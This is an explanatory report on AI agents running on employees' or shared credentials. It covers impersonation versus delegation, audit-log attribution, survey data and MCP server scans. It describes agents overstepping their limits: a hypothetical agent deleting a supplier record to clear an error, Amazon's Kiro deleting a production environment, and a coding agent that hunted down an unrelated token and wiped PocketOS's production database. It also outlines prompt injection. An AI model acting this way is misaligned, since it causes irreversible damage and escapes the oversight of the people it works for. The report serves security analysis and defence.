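# Credential sharing between humans and AI agents and the cost of unwinding it

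## What does it mean for an AI agent to use a person's credentials?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as reading mail, running commands, filling in forms and buying goods. Most of these systems require a login to tell users apart, so anyone who deploys an agent has to decide which login it will use. A company can give the agent its own account, with its own permissions and a named human owner. Credential sharing is quicker and means letting the agent use access that already belongs to a person or that people and programs share.

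*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says it quickly became common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. In January 2026, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2028, 90% of organisations that allow this will have to make a significant investment to undo it, as quoted in Descope's *Gartner IAM Adapts to Secure and Enable AI Agents*.

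### Logins, keys and tokens

When a system receives a request, authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization decides what the requester's account may do. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the agency's digital identity guidelines, defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs to a particular account. Two bank employees can log in the same way even if only one of them is allowed to release a large transfer.

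Authentication in this sense tests only for control of the password or the device. Credential sharing with agents works because software that presents the right password passes this test, and the system then attributes whatever follows to the account's owner. Practitioners use "credential" loosely, for anything that proves to a system who is asking or what they may do. NIST reserves the term for the record that ties an identity to an authenticator, but the loose sense is more useful for discussing agents because an agent can act with almost anything it covers.

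A password is a string that a person memorises and types. To avoid asking for it with every request, a site opens a session after a successful login. It gives the browser a secret, usually in a small file called a cookie, and the browser sends that secret with each later request. Anyone who copies the cookie can generally use the session until it ends, without knowing the password. Programs mostly use other credentials, such as API keys. An API key is a long string that a program sends when it calls a service through its API, the interface that the service offers to other software. NIST points out that an API key does not prove identity. Any person or program that has the key can make the call, and the key usually gives access to the whole service.

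An access token can limit access more precisely than a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes a token as a string that denotes a specific scope, lifetime and other attributes of access. The scope lists what the holder may do, such as read mail but not send it. OAuth is the common standard by which a person grants a program such a token without giving it a password. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and the server issues the printing service its own token.

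Before OAuth, she would have given the printing service her password, and Hardt lists the problems with that. The service had to store the password, typically in readable form. It got far more access to her account than it needed, with no time limit. She could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that had it. A break-in at any of those programs exposed the password and everything it protected. Hardt had ordinary web applications in mind, but these problems don't depend on what the program does with its access, so they all apply to an agent that holds a password today.

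Unlike a printing service, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as an attack in which a third party plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent does something its user never asked for. The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever eliminate the attack, because language models process both commands and content as text.

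### Dana's invoices

Suppose Dana handles supplier invoices for a mid-sized company, and her employer gives her an agent to do the routine work. The agent reads the invoices that arrive in her email. It also signs in to the web portal of one supplier that posts its invoices there instead of emailing them. It then enters each invoice in the accounting system and approves it for payment if the amount is within Dana's limit.

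The agent needs access to three systems, and Dana's employer has a different degree of control over each. The mail provider supports OAuth, so Dana can grant the agent a read-only token. The accounting system belongs to the employer, whose administrators could create an account for the agent with some effort. The portal belongs to the supplier. Dana logs in to it with a username and password, and it supports only human users.

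### Four forms of sharing

At the portal, Dana will most likely give the agent her password. She types it into the agent's instructions or saves it in the agent's settings, and the agent fills in the login page as she would. This leaves a copy of the password outside her password manager, and perhaps another in a chat history. The agent might also ask her for the password. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent can use such a request to get a user's password and then impersonate the user. The protocol's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information.

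An agent can also work in a browser where the person is already logged in. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, runs its own browser and pauses at login pages to ask the user to take over. OpenAI takes no screenshots while the user has control, which helps keep the password from the agent. The user then hands the browser back, and the agent continues in the open session, whose cookies persist between uses. If Dana logs in to the accounting system this way, the agent never learns her password but can do most of what the password would allow until the session ends.

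OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas went further by putting the agent in the user's everyday browser, with access to sites where the user was already logged in. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). Atlas also had a logged-out mode in which, according to OpenAI's help page, the agent used none of the existing cookies. OpenAI recommended this mode for tasks that need no login, such as holiday research. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how browser agents leak private information, reports that these agents more commonly log in as the user when a task requires it and keep the same browser profile for the whole session. Dana's login for one invoice is therefore still active when the agent moves on to a page that somebody else wrote.

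Scopes do little to limit a browser agent, which clicks and types on pages built for people. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, observes that such an agent bypasses the controls that services attach to their APIs. A service can issue a token that permits reading and forbids payment, but an agent on a logged-in web page can use every button that Dana's account has.

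Coding agents get access even less formally. When the developer who maintains the links between Dana's accounting system and the company's bank starts a coding agent on his laptop, the operating system gives it his rights unless he arranges otherwise. His laptop holds keys to the company's code repository, its cloud servers and perhaps its live database, some in the tools he uses every day and some in plain text. NIST lists configuration files, notes and logs among the places where people leave such keys unprotected. When the agent runs a command that uses a stored key, the server records the developer as the user. He never decided to share a credential, and he may not remember that half of these keys exist, but the agent can come across them while looking for a way to finish its task.

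In the remaining form, the agent uses an account that doesn't belong to any one person. A service account is an account made for software, and several programs often share one. Suppose the accounting system has a service account called svc-finance that imports bank statements every night, and two of Dana's colleagues also know its key and use it to fix failed imports. Connecting the agent through svc-finance takes a few minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that this brings in the worst practices associated with service accounts: long-lived credentials that developers embed in configuration, with standing permissions that nobody reviews. The import does the same thing every night, whereas an agent chooses its actions while it runs, based on inputs the developer never saw, and can pass work on to other agents.

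### Impersonation and delegation

When an agent uses a person's password, browser session or developer keys, the system at the other end cannot distinguish the agent from the person. The technical term for this is impersonation, which does not imply bad faith. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, explains that when A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". It distinguishes this from delegation, in which B passes some of her rights to A, but A keeps its own identity and whoever receives the request understands that A is representing B.

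A shared service account fits neither definition well. The agent does not pass for Dana, since her name appears nowhere, but it has no identity of its own either. The accounting system receives only the name of an account that many users share.

Both impersonation and delegation can grant broad or narrow access. In the standard, Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation that is limited in scope or time, or to a single use, so a token could let the agent read Dana's mail for one hour and still carry only her name. An employer could also register the agent under its own name and give it every right that Dana has. A mistake would then do as much damage as if the agent had used Dana's credentials, though the log would record it more clearly. A sound arrangement needs both to establish who acts on whose behalf and to limit the authority that each agent receives. *Rethinking Access Control for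 AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, calls the first identity binding and the second delegation, a narrower use of that term than the one above.

OAuth by itself also does not guarantee that the agent's involvement is visible. The login server records which program received the token, but the application that carries out the request may log only the user's name. South reports that when an agent calls a service on a user's behalf, the resulting log entry is often no different from one for the user's own action. As a remedy, South and the 2020 standard describe a token that identifies both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it.

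Such a token can hold much more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that it name the human principal, the task, the permitted tools and types of action, where the agent may send data, a budget and an expiry time, none of which a password states. Dana's agent might hold a token that lets it enter supplier invoices and approve them up to her limit until six o'clock this evening, but not add a new supplier or change a bank account number. Few accounting systems can express all these details today.

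### What the log records

Say that at 09:14 on a Tuesday the agent approves invoice 4471, for $8,200. The accounting system writes one line in its log, and what goes into that line depends on how the agent got in. In simplified form:

| How the agent got in | Time | Account | Acting for | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation (Dana's login) | 09:14 | dana | (empty) | Approved invoice 4471, $8,200 |
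| Shared service account | 09:14 | svc-finance | (empty) | Approved invoice 4471, $8,200 |
| Delegation | 09:14 | invoice-agent | dana | Approved invoice 4471, $8,200 |

The log entry is the same whether Dana approves the invoice by hand or the agent approves it through impersonation. An auditor who wants to know which happened has to look elsewhere, perhaps in the records of the agent's vendor, if the vendor kept any and will release them. Security specialists would call this a failure of non-repudiation, which NIST's glossary defines as protection against a person falsely denying that they performed a transaction. Dana can blame the agent for an approval she gave herself, and if the agent made the error, nothing in the accounting system shows that it was not hers.

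The svc-finance line at least suggests that Dana did not click the button. But the payment could still have come from the agent, the nightly import or either of the two colleagues who know the key, and if a second department connects its own agent through the same account next month, there will be one more possible source. The line also doesn't link the payment to Dana, whose instructions the agent was following.

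With delegation, the auditor can see from one line which agent acted and for whom. The line shows that Dana had authorised the agent to approve invoices, but not whether she would have approved this one. If a forger had hidden instructions in the invoice and the agent had obeyed them, the entry would still show a valid approval by a correctly identified agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out more generally in *AI Identity* that a credential which verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

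The arrangements also differ in what it takes to stop the agent. If the agent is using Dana's login, an administrator has to end her sessions and change her password, and she is locked out until she has the new one. Switching off svc-finance stops the nightly import along with the agent. Disabling invoice-agent stops that agent, and Dana can keep working.

Dana's employer can make this choice for the accounting system but not for the supplier's portal, which has one account for her and no way to register an agent. The portal will therefore log the agent's actions under her name. NIST sees the same difficulty with consumer services, which have little control over how an agent identifies itself and may struggle to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is looking at agent authenticators tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as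 still in its early phases.

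## Why do agents so often run on human credentials, and how common is it?

Many employers let an agent use an existing login even when they could give it its own account, as Dana's employer could in the accounting system. Some of their reasons are technical, and others concern who has the time and authority to set up an account.

### Logins designed for people

Otsuka and colleagues trace part of the problem to the standards behind company logins. SAML, which lets an employee use one login for many applications, relies on a browser session, and they conclude that it fails completely for agents. They rate OAuth as a partial fit because it handles delegation from a person to a program well but doesn't handle further delegation from one agent to another. If an application accepts only SAML logins, the practical way to give an agent access is for a person to log in and let the agent take over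 the session.

Services with an API are often unprepared too. Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, but only 13.2% considered those APIs ready for agents. Most APIs are designed for human developers, who read the documentation and ask a colleague when it makes no sense. Readiness covers more than logging in, so the figure is only weak evidence about credentials.

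### Inherited rights

The coding agent on the developer's laptop could use his keys without anyone granting it access, because a program normally runs with the rights of the user who starts it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) developed around this default. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools, such as database search or messaging. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes local servers from remote ones. The agent's application starts a local server on the user's machine, inside the same trust boundary, so the server can use whatever the user has there. A remote server accepts connections over a network and needs the same protection as any web application.

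The first version of the protocol, from November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its origins as a local tool. A revision in March 2025 required OAuth for remote logins, and two more revisions followed that year. Zhou and colleagues suggest these rapid changes may help explain why practice is so uneven.

Agents also inherit access inside business applications. Project trackers, customer databases and automation services now let employees build their own agents. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes anonymised data on such agents that the security company Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Some platforms give each agent a dedicated account, but often the agent works through the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who set it up, or through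 a connection that a team shares. If a sales manager builds an agent in the customer database, it can reach everything the manager can.

### The work of setting up an agent account

Running an agent on a person's login also saves the employer from designing new permissions. Before Dana's agent can have its own account, somebody has to decide which suppliers it may see, how much it may approve and whether it may correct an invoice after entering it. The employer settled most of these questions when it gave Dana her job, and an agent that uses her login has the same permissions she does.

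In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals about AI agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that most of their organisations based an agent's access on rules written into the automation or on the requester's permissions. Only a minority based it on the agent's own permissions. The association's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 52% of respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for humans or other systems.

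It is often unclear who would design a better way to give agents access. Security leads were responsible for agent access at 28% of the organisations, developers or engineers at 21% and the IT department at 19%. Identity and access specialists, who manage access for employees, had primary responsibility at only 9%.

The technical work also takes time. In the same survey, 43% of respondents said the login and credential work for a typical agent takes one to ten days of engineering, according to Help Net Security, and 32% did not know. Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven. Together, the figures suggest roughly 7 to 70 days of work for such a company, compared with an afternoon to connect the same agents through svc-finance. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

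*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes a team that wanted agents to use Globus, a set of online services for research data and computing that relies on OAuth. Hosting the MCP servers centrally would have taken time, because the team would have had to pass tokens around securely, renew them as they expired, keep sessions alive and request further scopes as tasks changed. The team instead ran the servers locally, in each user's trusted environment, where a small component takes the user through the login and asks for additional scopes when a task needs them. The researchers valued the simplicity and liked that users kept direct control of their logins.

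Registration is another obstacle for anyone who offers a remote server. Under OAuth, a program normally has to register with the login server before it can request a token. A popular MCP server may receive requests from desktop applications, code editors, command-line tools and cloud agents, and Zhou and colleagues note that registering every copy by hand is hard to scale. Of the 2,428 OAuth-protected servers they found, 1,118 advertised automatic registration. This removes the manual work, but it registers software and doesn't by itself give each agent an identity with a named human owner.

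### Agents that do not declare themselves

When a website blocks agents that identify themselves, an agent's maker has a reason to disguise it as an ordinary customer, and running it in a customer's logged-in browser helps it pass as one. Amazon has accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising a shopping agent in this way.

Few agents identify themselves in a form that a website can check. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites data from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Arkose considered 77.4% of all agent sessions legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. Yet in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions, the website received no verified information about the agent or the person behind it. If Arkose's classification is right, a site that blocks all agents would turn away many real customers.

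These figures are consistent with the idea that blocking leads agents to hide, but they don't establish it. An agent may not identify itself because its maker never built in a disclosure, or because the website can't verify one. Of all the causes, blocking has the weakest evidence.

### Tools that employees connect themselves

Much of the sharing happens without the employer deciding anything. A March 2026 survey commissioned by the login company Okta covered 492 knowledge workers who had recently worked with AI. According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% had used an AI tool for work without approval. Asked why, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal, and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval.

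Employees who go around the IT department can't reasonably ask it to create an account for their agent, so they can share only their own access, often with one click. Most of the connections Nudge Security saw between AI tools and business systems were OAuth grants, which an employee creates by clicking "allow" when a tool requests permission to read email, files or messages. The data then travels directly between cloud services without crossing the company's network, where monitoring software might detect it. Markovic reports that 74% of the organisations had at least one connection to an Anthropic product and 67% had one to an OpenAI product.

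Security departments tend to find out about AI tools after the tools already have access. Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, an identity software company, surveyed 235 security chiefs and other senior security leaders at large companies. Three-quarters had discovered unauthorised, unmonitored AI tools with credentials or elevated access, Dataconomy reports.

### The case for using the person's access

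Security is a good reason to keep an agent within its user's access. Suppose Dana looks after sixty suppliers and may approve invoices of up to $10,000, while the service account svc-finance can read every supplier's records and change any payment. If the agent runs on svc-finance and Dana asks about a supplier whose records she isn't allowed to see, only the agent's instructions can keep it from answering, and a cleverly worded request or planted text may get around them. If the agent runs on Dana's access, the accounting system refuses the request, just as it would if she had made it herself.

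In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, an agent's reachable surface is the data, systems and actions available to it, plus the places it can send information. Its effective blast radius is the damage it could still do despite security controls. With Dana's access, the agent has a much smaller reachable surface than with svc-finance's, and an attacker who takes control of it through a forged invoice can do less damage.

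Zhou and colleagues found a company that had built an MCP server on top of its customer database for internal use and mistakenly left out any login. Anyone who could connect to the server could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out, and checking each user's permissions would have limited employees to the records they were allowed to see.

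The argument works best for someone like Dana, whose permissions are narrow, and only if the system checks her current permissions every time the agent makes a request. It is much weaker for an administrator or a senior developer. The developer's laptop holds keys to the code repository and the cloud servers, so an agent with his access may be able to do more harm than one using a service account with limited permissions. Even Dana's login exposes less than svc-finance only because svc-finance has such broad access. A new account that could only read invoices from her sixty suppliers would expose less than either.

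Employers set a person's permissions for a whole job, but an agent usually does only a small part of it. Dana can change a supplier's bank details because she occasionally has to, but an agent that only enters invoices never needs to. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than necessary. Employers also set permissions with a person's pace in mind. A limit of $10,000 per invoice is a reasonable safeguard when Dana approves thirty invoices a day and would notice something odd. If a forger misled an agent, it could approve a hundred invoices of $9,000, all within her limit, for a total of $900,000 before anyone looked.

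Mirroring also fails when the agent runs on one person's credentials but someone else uses it. If the sales manager shares her agent with a new trainee and it still runs on her credentials, the trainee can ask it for anything she can see. Nudge Security warns that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles, and OAuth grants last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. The agent then has permissions that its creator no longer has.

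These are reasons to limit the agent to what its user may do, but that does not require the agent to impersonate the user. With delegation, the accounting system can check both Dana's permissions and the agent's, and allow only what both permit. Dana's limits still apply, the agent can have tighter ones, and the log shows which of them acted. Impersonation is just the easiest way to apply Dana's limits to the agent, though at the supplier's portal it is the only way.

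### What organisations report

In the SANS Institute's 2026 identity survey, 74% of organisations were deploying AI systems that need credentials to work autonomously, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. Several other surveys covered which credentials such systems use.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey is the most detailed. Respondents reported how their organisation represents an agent when it performs an action, and could choose more than one answer. The most common answer, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which is one that belongs to a piece of running software. Shared or generic service accounts followed at 43%, dedicated agent identities at 36% and human users' identities at 31%, while 12% were unsure. Separately, 68% said they could not clearly distinguish the actions of agents from those of humans.

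The answers add up to 174%, so many organisations use more than one arrangement. The 43% that use shared accounts and the 31% that use human identities may therefore overlap, and the share that does at least one of the two could be anywhere from 43% to 74%. The survey counted organisations, not agents, although the announcement presents the results under the heading "Most AI agents borrow identities". A company with one agent on an employee's login and two hundred on dedicated accounts would count towards the 31%.

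Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for this survey and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysts analyzed the results. Aembit had good reason to ask about the problems its product addresses, though this doesn't prove the survey is biased.

VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reported some credential sharing at 69% of companies. The technology news site surveyed 107 companies in June 2026, all with more than 100 employees. About a third (32%) said every agent had its own managed identity with limited permissions. Nearly half (48%) said some agents had one but many still shared credentials, and 32% said their agents mostly ran on shared API keys or on borrowed human and service-account credentials. Some companies chose more than one answer, so VentureBeat calculated the 69% by counting each company once if it chose either of the answers that involve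 sharing, which gave 74 of the 107.

The answers are not entirely consistent. About 34 of the 107 companies (32%) said every agent had its own identity, but VentureBeat counted only 22 such companies when it compared companies by how they handle credentials. About a dozen respondents thus seem to have said both that every agent had its own identity and that some agents shared credentials, perhaps because they had different groups of agents in mind. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way on the 69%, but this sample was self-selected, which adds an error that nobody can calculate. VentureBeat calls the results directional. Its *Agentic security* reports a later survey wave that found sharing in nearly two-thirds of agent fleets, too close to the June figure to show a trend.

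In VentureBeat's survey, 47 of the 74 companies with some credential sharing (63.5%) had a security incident or near miss in the past year, compared with 9 of the 22 without any (40.9%). The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance because the second group is so small. Companies that give every agent its own identity may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

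Postman's survey is far larger but has a narrower focus on how agents log in to APIs. About four in ten respondents had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, and about a third gave agents their own identity. Only a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, so many of the undecided probably had no such agents yet. Where agents use the same credentials as other API clients, they look like any other script. That is closer to the svc-finance arrangement than to the use of Dana's password, so the three in ten figure is not evidence that agents use employees' logins.

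Postman's results suggest that better-organised companies don't avoid the problem. Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to keep a list of their agents, name an owner for each and give every agent its own identity. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't work this way at all. Pogorelec's explanation is that the first group runs many more agents and so has more opportunities to take shortcuts. Postman's researchers caution that this is a correlation and that executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do every day, are overrepresented in the first group.

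Otsuka and colleagues cite another survey, in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. The figure for independent identities may be lower because the question was stricter, since a company can give agents separate accounts without managing them as independent identities.

### What workers report

In an Okta survey of workers, 16% said they had entered, uploaded or shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool or agent in the previous six months. The share was over 20% among those who used unapproved tools. They make up about half the sample, so around one in ten of the remaining workers must have shared credentials too.

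The 16% could overstate or understate credential sharing with agents. The question covered chatbots as well as agents, so the figure could include a worker who pasted a configuration file containing a password into a chatbot, even though no agent logged in. But it leaves out workers who gave a tool access to their email by clicking "allow", or who let an agent use a browser where they were already logged in. Okta sells products for managing agents' identities and, like Aembit, benefits from alarming results.

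The surveys of IT and security staff may miss some of the credential sharing. In Okta's survey, 90% of the executives polled were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used, but more than half of the workers had used tools without approval. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300 security chiefs and other security executives, fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. Someone who doesn't know that an agent exists can't report whose password it uses. The 31% in the Cloud Security Alliance survey is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for organisations similar to those in the sample.

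### What scans of tool servers found

Researchers have also measured logins directly. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index devices and services on the internet to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 live remote servers that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

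Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% relied on a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined closely were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure overstates the danger to real businesses. Fixed tokens and keys matter more for credential sharing because anyone who holds one can use it. Zhou and colleagues observe that these credentials provide no standard way for a user to log in, give consent and link an account.

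*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a much worse result. Of the 414 internet-facing MCP servers it audited through direct interaction, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Most of these were either open to everyone or used a fixed token, which in many documented cases was predictable or empty. The difference from the first study probably reflects how the servers were selected. Open servers are the easiest to audit, so they are likely to make up a larger share of an audited sample than of all servers that respond to an initial request. Zhou and colleagues' figures are the better guide to remote servers in general.

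*Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools, across a pool of 640 servers, that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. A command normally runs with the rights of the account that started the server, whoever sends it, so anyone on the internet can inherit those rights through such a tool.

Both studies examined how clients get access to MCP servers. An MCP server often has to log in to another service, such as a mail provider or a customer database, and a scan from outside usually can't show whose credentials it uses to do so. A server that requires clients to log in with OAuth may still use one employee's API key to reach the other service. Such scans also miss local servers, where agents inherit access most directly.

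### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it counted | What it asked or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals | Kinds of identity that the organisation's agents use (several answers possible) | 43% shared service accounts, 31% human identities |
| VentureBeat | 107 companies with more than 100 employees | Whether any agents share credentials | 69% yes |
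| Postman, via Pogorelec | Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | How agents log in to APIs | About 30% like any other API client |
| Okta | 492 knowledge workers | Whether they gave an AI tool a login or password in the past six months | 16% yes |
| Arkose Labs, via Stojan | Agent sessions classified as legitimate | Whether the agent verifiably disclosed its identity | 97.7% no |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 remote MCP servers | What a client needs to get in | 40.55% nothing, 29.00% a fixed token or key |

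Much of the spread in these figures comes from whether they count companies or people. VentureBeat's 69% includes any company where at least two agents share a key, so this kind of figure rises as companies add agents, even if each new agent is less likely to share. Okta's 16% is a share of people. In a company with a thousand workers like those surveyed, about 160 would have recently given a password to an AI tool. The Cloud Security Alliance's 31% would also include that company if an agent used even one of those passwords and the person answering the survey knew about it.

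Much of the remaining difference comes from definitions. VentureBeat's 69% includes agents that share a key with one another and have never used an employee's login, while the 31% covers only the use of human identities. The 31% is the most direct estimate of how many organisations let an agent act as a particular person, but it rests on about 70 respondents.

None of these figures measures the share of agents that run on a person's credentials. Nudge Security's data could come closest because it records agents and their connections rather than opinions about them, but Markovic says only that agents "often" borrow their creator's access and gives no percentage.

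## What happens when an agent makes a mistake under an employee's access?

An agent can do harm without being attacked. It may misread a task, misjudge what a command will affect, or try to clear an obstacle it should have reported. People make the same mistakes under their own logins, and most companies designed their permissions, approvals and records for people. Those controls work less well when an agent uses an employee's access.

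### A duplicate supplier

Suppose the accounting system rejects an invoice because it holds two records for the same supplier. Dana would ask the colleague who maintains the supplier list, but her agent, running on her login, deletes the record that looks older. The invoice goes through. The deleted record held the supplier's current bank details and three payments due on Friday.

The system accepted the deletion because Dana is allowed to delete supplier records. She does it perhaps twice a year, and the permission is fairly harmless while she has no reason to use it. An agent trying to get past an error message might use any permission the login has, so it can make a serious mistake even on a small task.

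Some agents rarely need to change anything. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read information. The team gives it read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and an engineer decides what to do about each diagnosis. If it used an engineer's login instead, it could change live systems, which its job almost never requires.

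Many safeguards work by making a person hesitate. A dialog box asks Dana whether she really wants to delete the record, or makes her type the supplier's name first. An agent using the web page can click the button or type the name. An agent calling the API may bypass the dialog, because designers often build it only into the page.

Requiring a second approver offers better protection, but how much depends on how the company enforces the rule. If the accounting system requires a manager's approval for every deletion, it stops the agent just as it would stop Dana. If the rule is only a departmental custom, or the system exempts trusted staff, the agent can use Dana's login to delete records without approval. And if the manager also lets an agent handle his approvals, the log will show that he and Dana agreed to a change neither of them reviewed.

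The damage is also harder to repair. Once the supplier complains, Dana's employer will want to know what else the agent changed. Say Dana made 300 changes that week and the agent made 40 through her account. If the agent had its own account, an administrator could list the 40 and check them. Since all 340 are under Dana's name, someone has to go through the whole list, or rely on her memory and whatever the agent's vendor recorded. Reversing everything would undo a week of her correct work. Some cloud systems can now tell the two apart. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) covers a feature of Amazon's access controls that separates human actions from agent actions.

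Meanwhile the employer wants the agent to stop. Cutting off its access also locks Dana out, just when the company needs her knowledge of the suppliers to sort out the payments. The alternative is to ask her to switch the agent off and hope that no other copy of it has the password. Okta (2026), announcing a product for managing agents, writes that most organisations deploy them without ways to shut them down. That is a vendor's claim, and the two best-documented accidents of the past year offer little evidence about this problem, because neither outcome depended on how quickly somebody could cut the agent off.

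### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such changes.

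Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer had inquired about the interruption, which it called brief without giving a duration. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a piece of work. The spokesperson added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

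The two accounts largely agree on the agent's permissions. The breadth of the engineer's role can explain the interruption only if Kiro was acting with that role, as the Financial Times also reported. Amazon concedes that the role was broader than it should have been. Neither account mentions a narrower set of permissions for the agent.

Amazon also argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same outcome. This is correct as far as the access controls go, since an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but it doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but only error rates for comparable work could test that.

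Afterwards, AWS gave staff more training and made peer review mandatory for production access (access to the live systems that customers depend on). These measures are compatible with Amazon's explanation but don't confirm it, since a company would sensibly add a second reviewer even after a purely human error. The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile them with that explanation because AWS introduced them only after the event. The Stack makes the more useful point that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. If the engineer who starts Kiro is also allowed to review its work, he is approving a change made with his own permissions, and no second person checks it.

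The argument over how to describe such events has continued. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool, and Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". Fortune (2026) reported in March on a further group of incidents at Amazon. The company said that only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause that one. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that the reference disappeared before the meeting about those incidents. If agents had their own entries in the logs, Amazon could count the changes they made. It could still call the result user error, because that judgment depends on who was responsible for limiting the agent's permissions.

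### The deleted PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry also dates the deletion to 24 April.

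According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. It lacked a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. A single API call then deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

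The agent used a token it had found, not a login given to it for this work, and the token had broad powers. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses under which PocketOS's services appear, and he writes that he would never have stored it had he known it could delete data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes the agent as having production-level access. Although its task was confined to staging, in practice the agent had that access as soon as it could read the file containing the token.

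Crane and Railway disagree about why the token could do so much. Crane maintains that Railway does not let customers restrict tokens and that every token is "effectively root", able to do anything. According to Abdelwahab in Railway's own report, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even one environment within it. This token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that the page where customers create tokens did not make the choice obvious.

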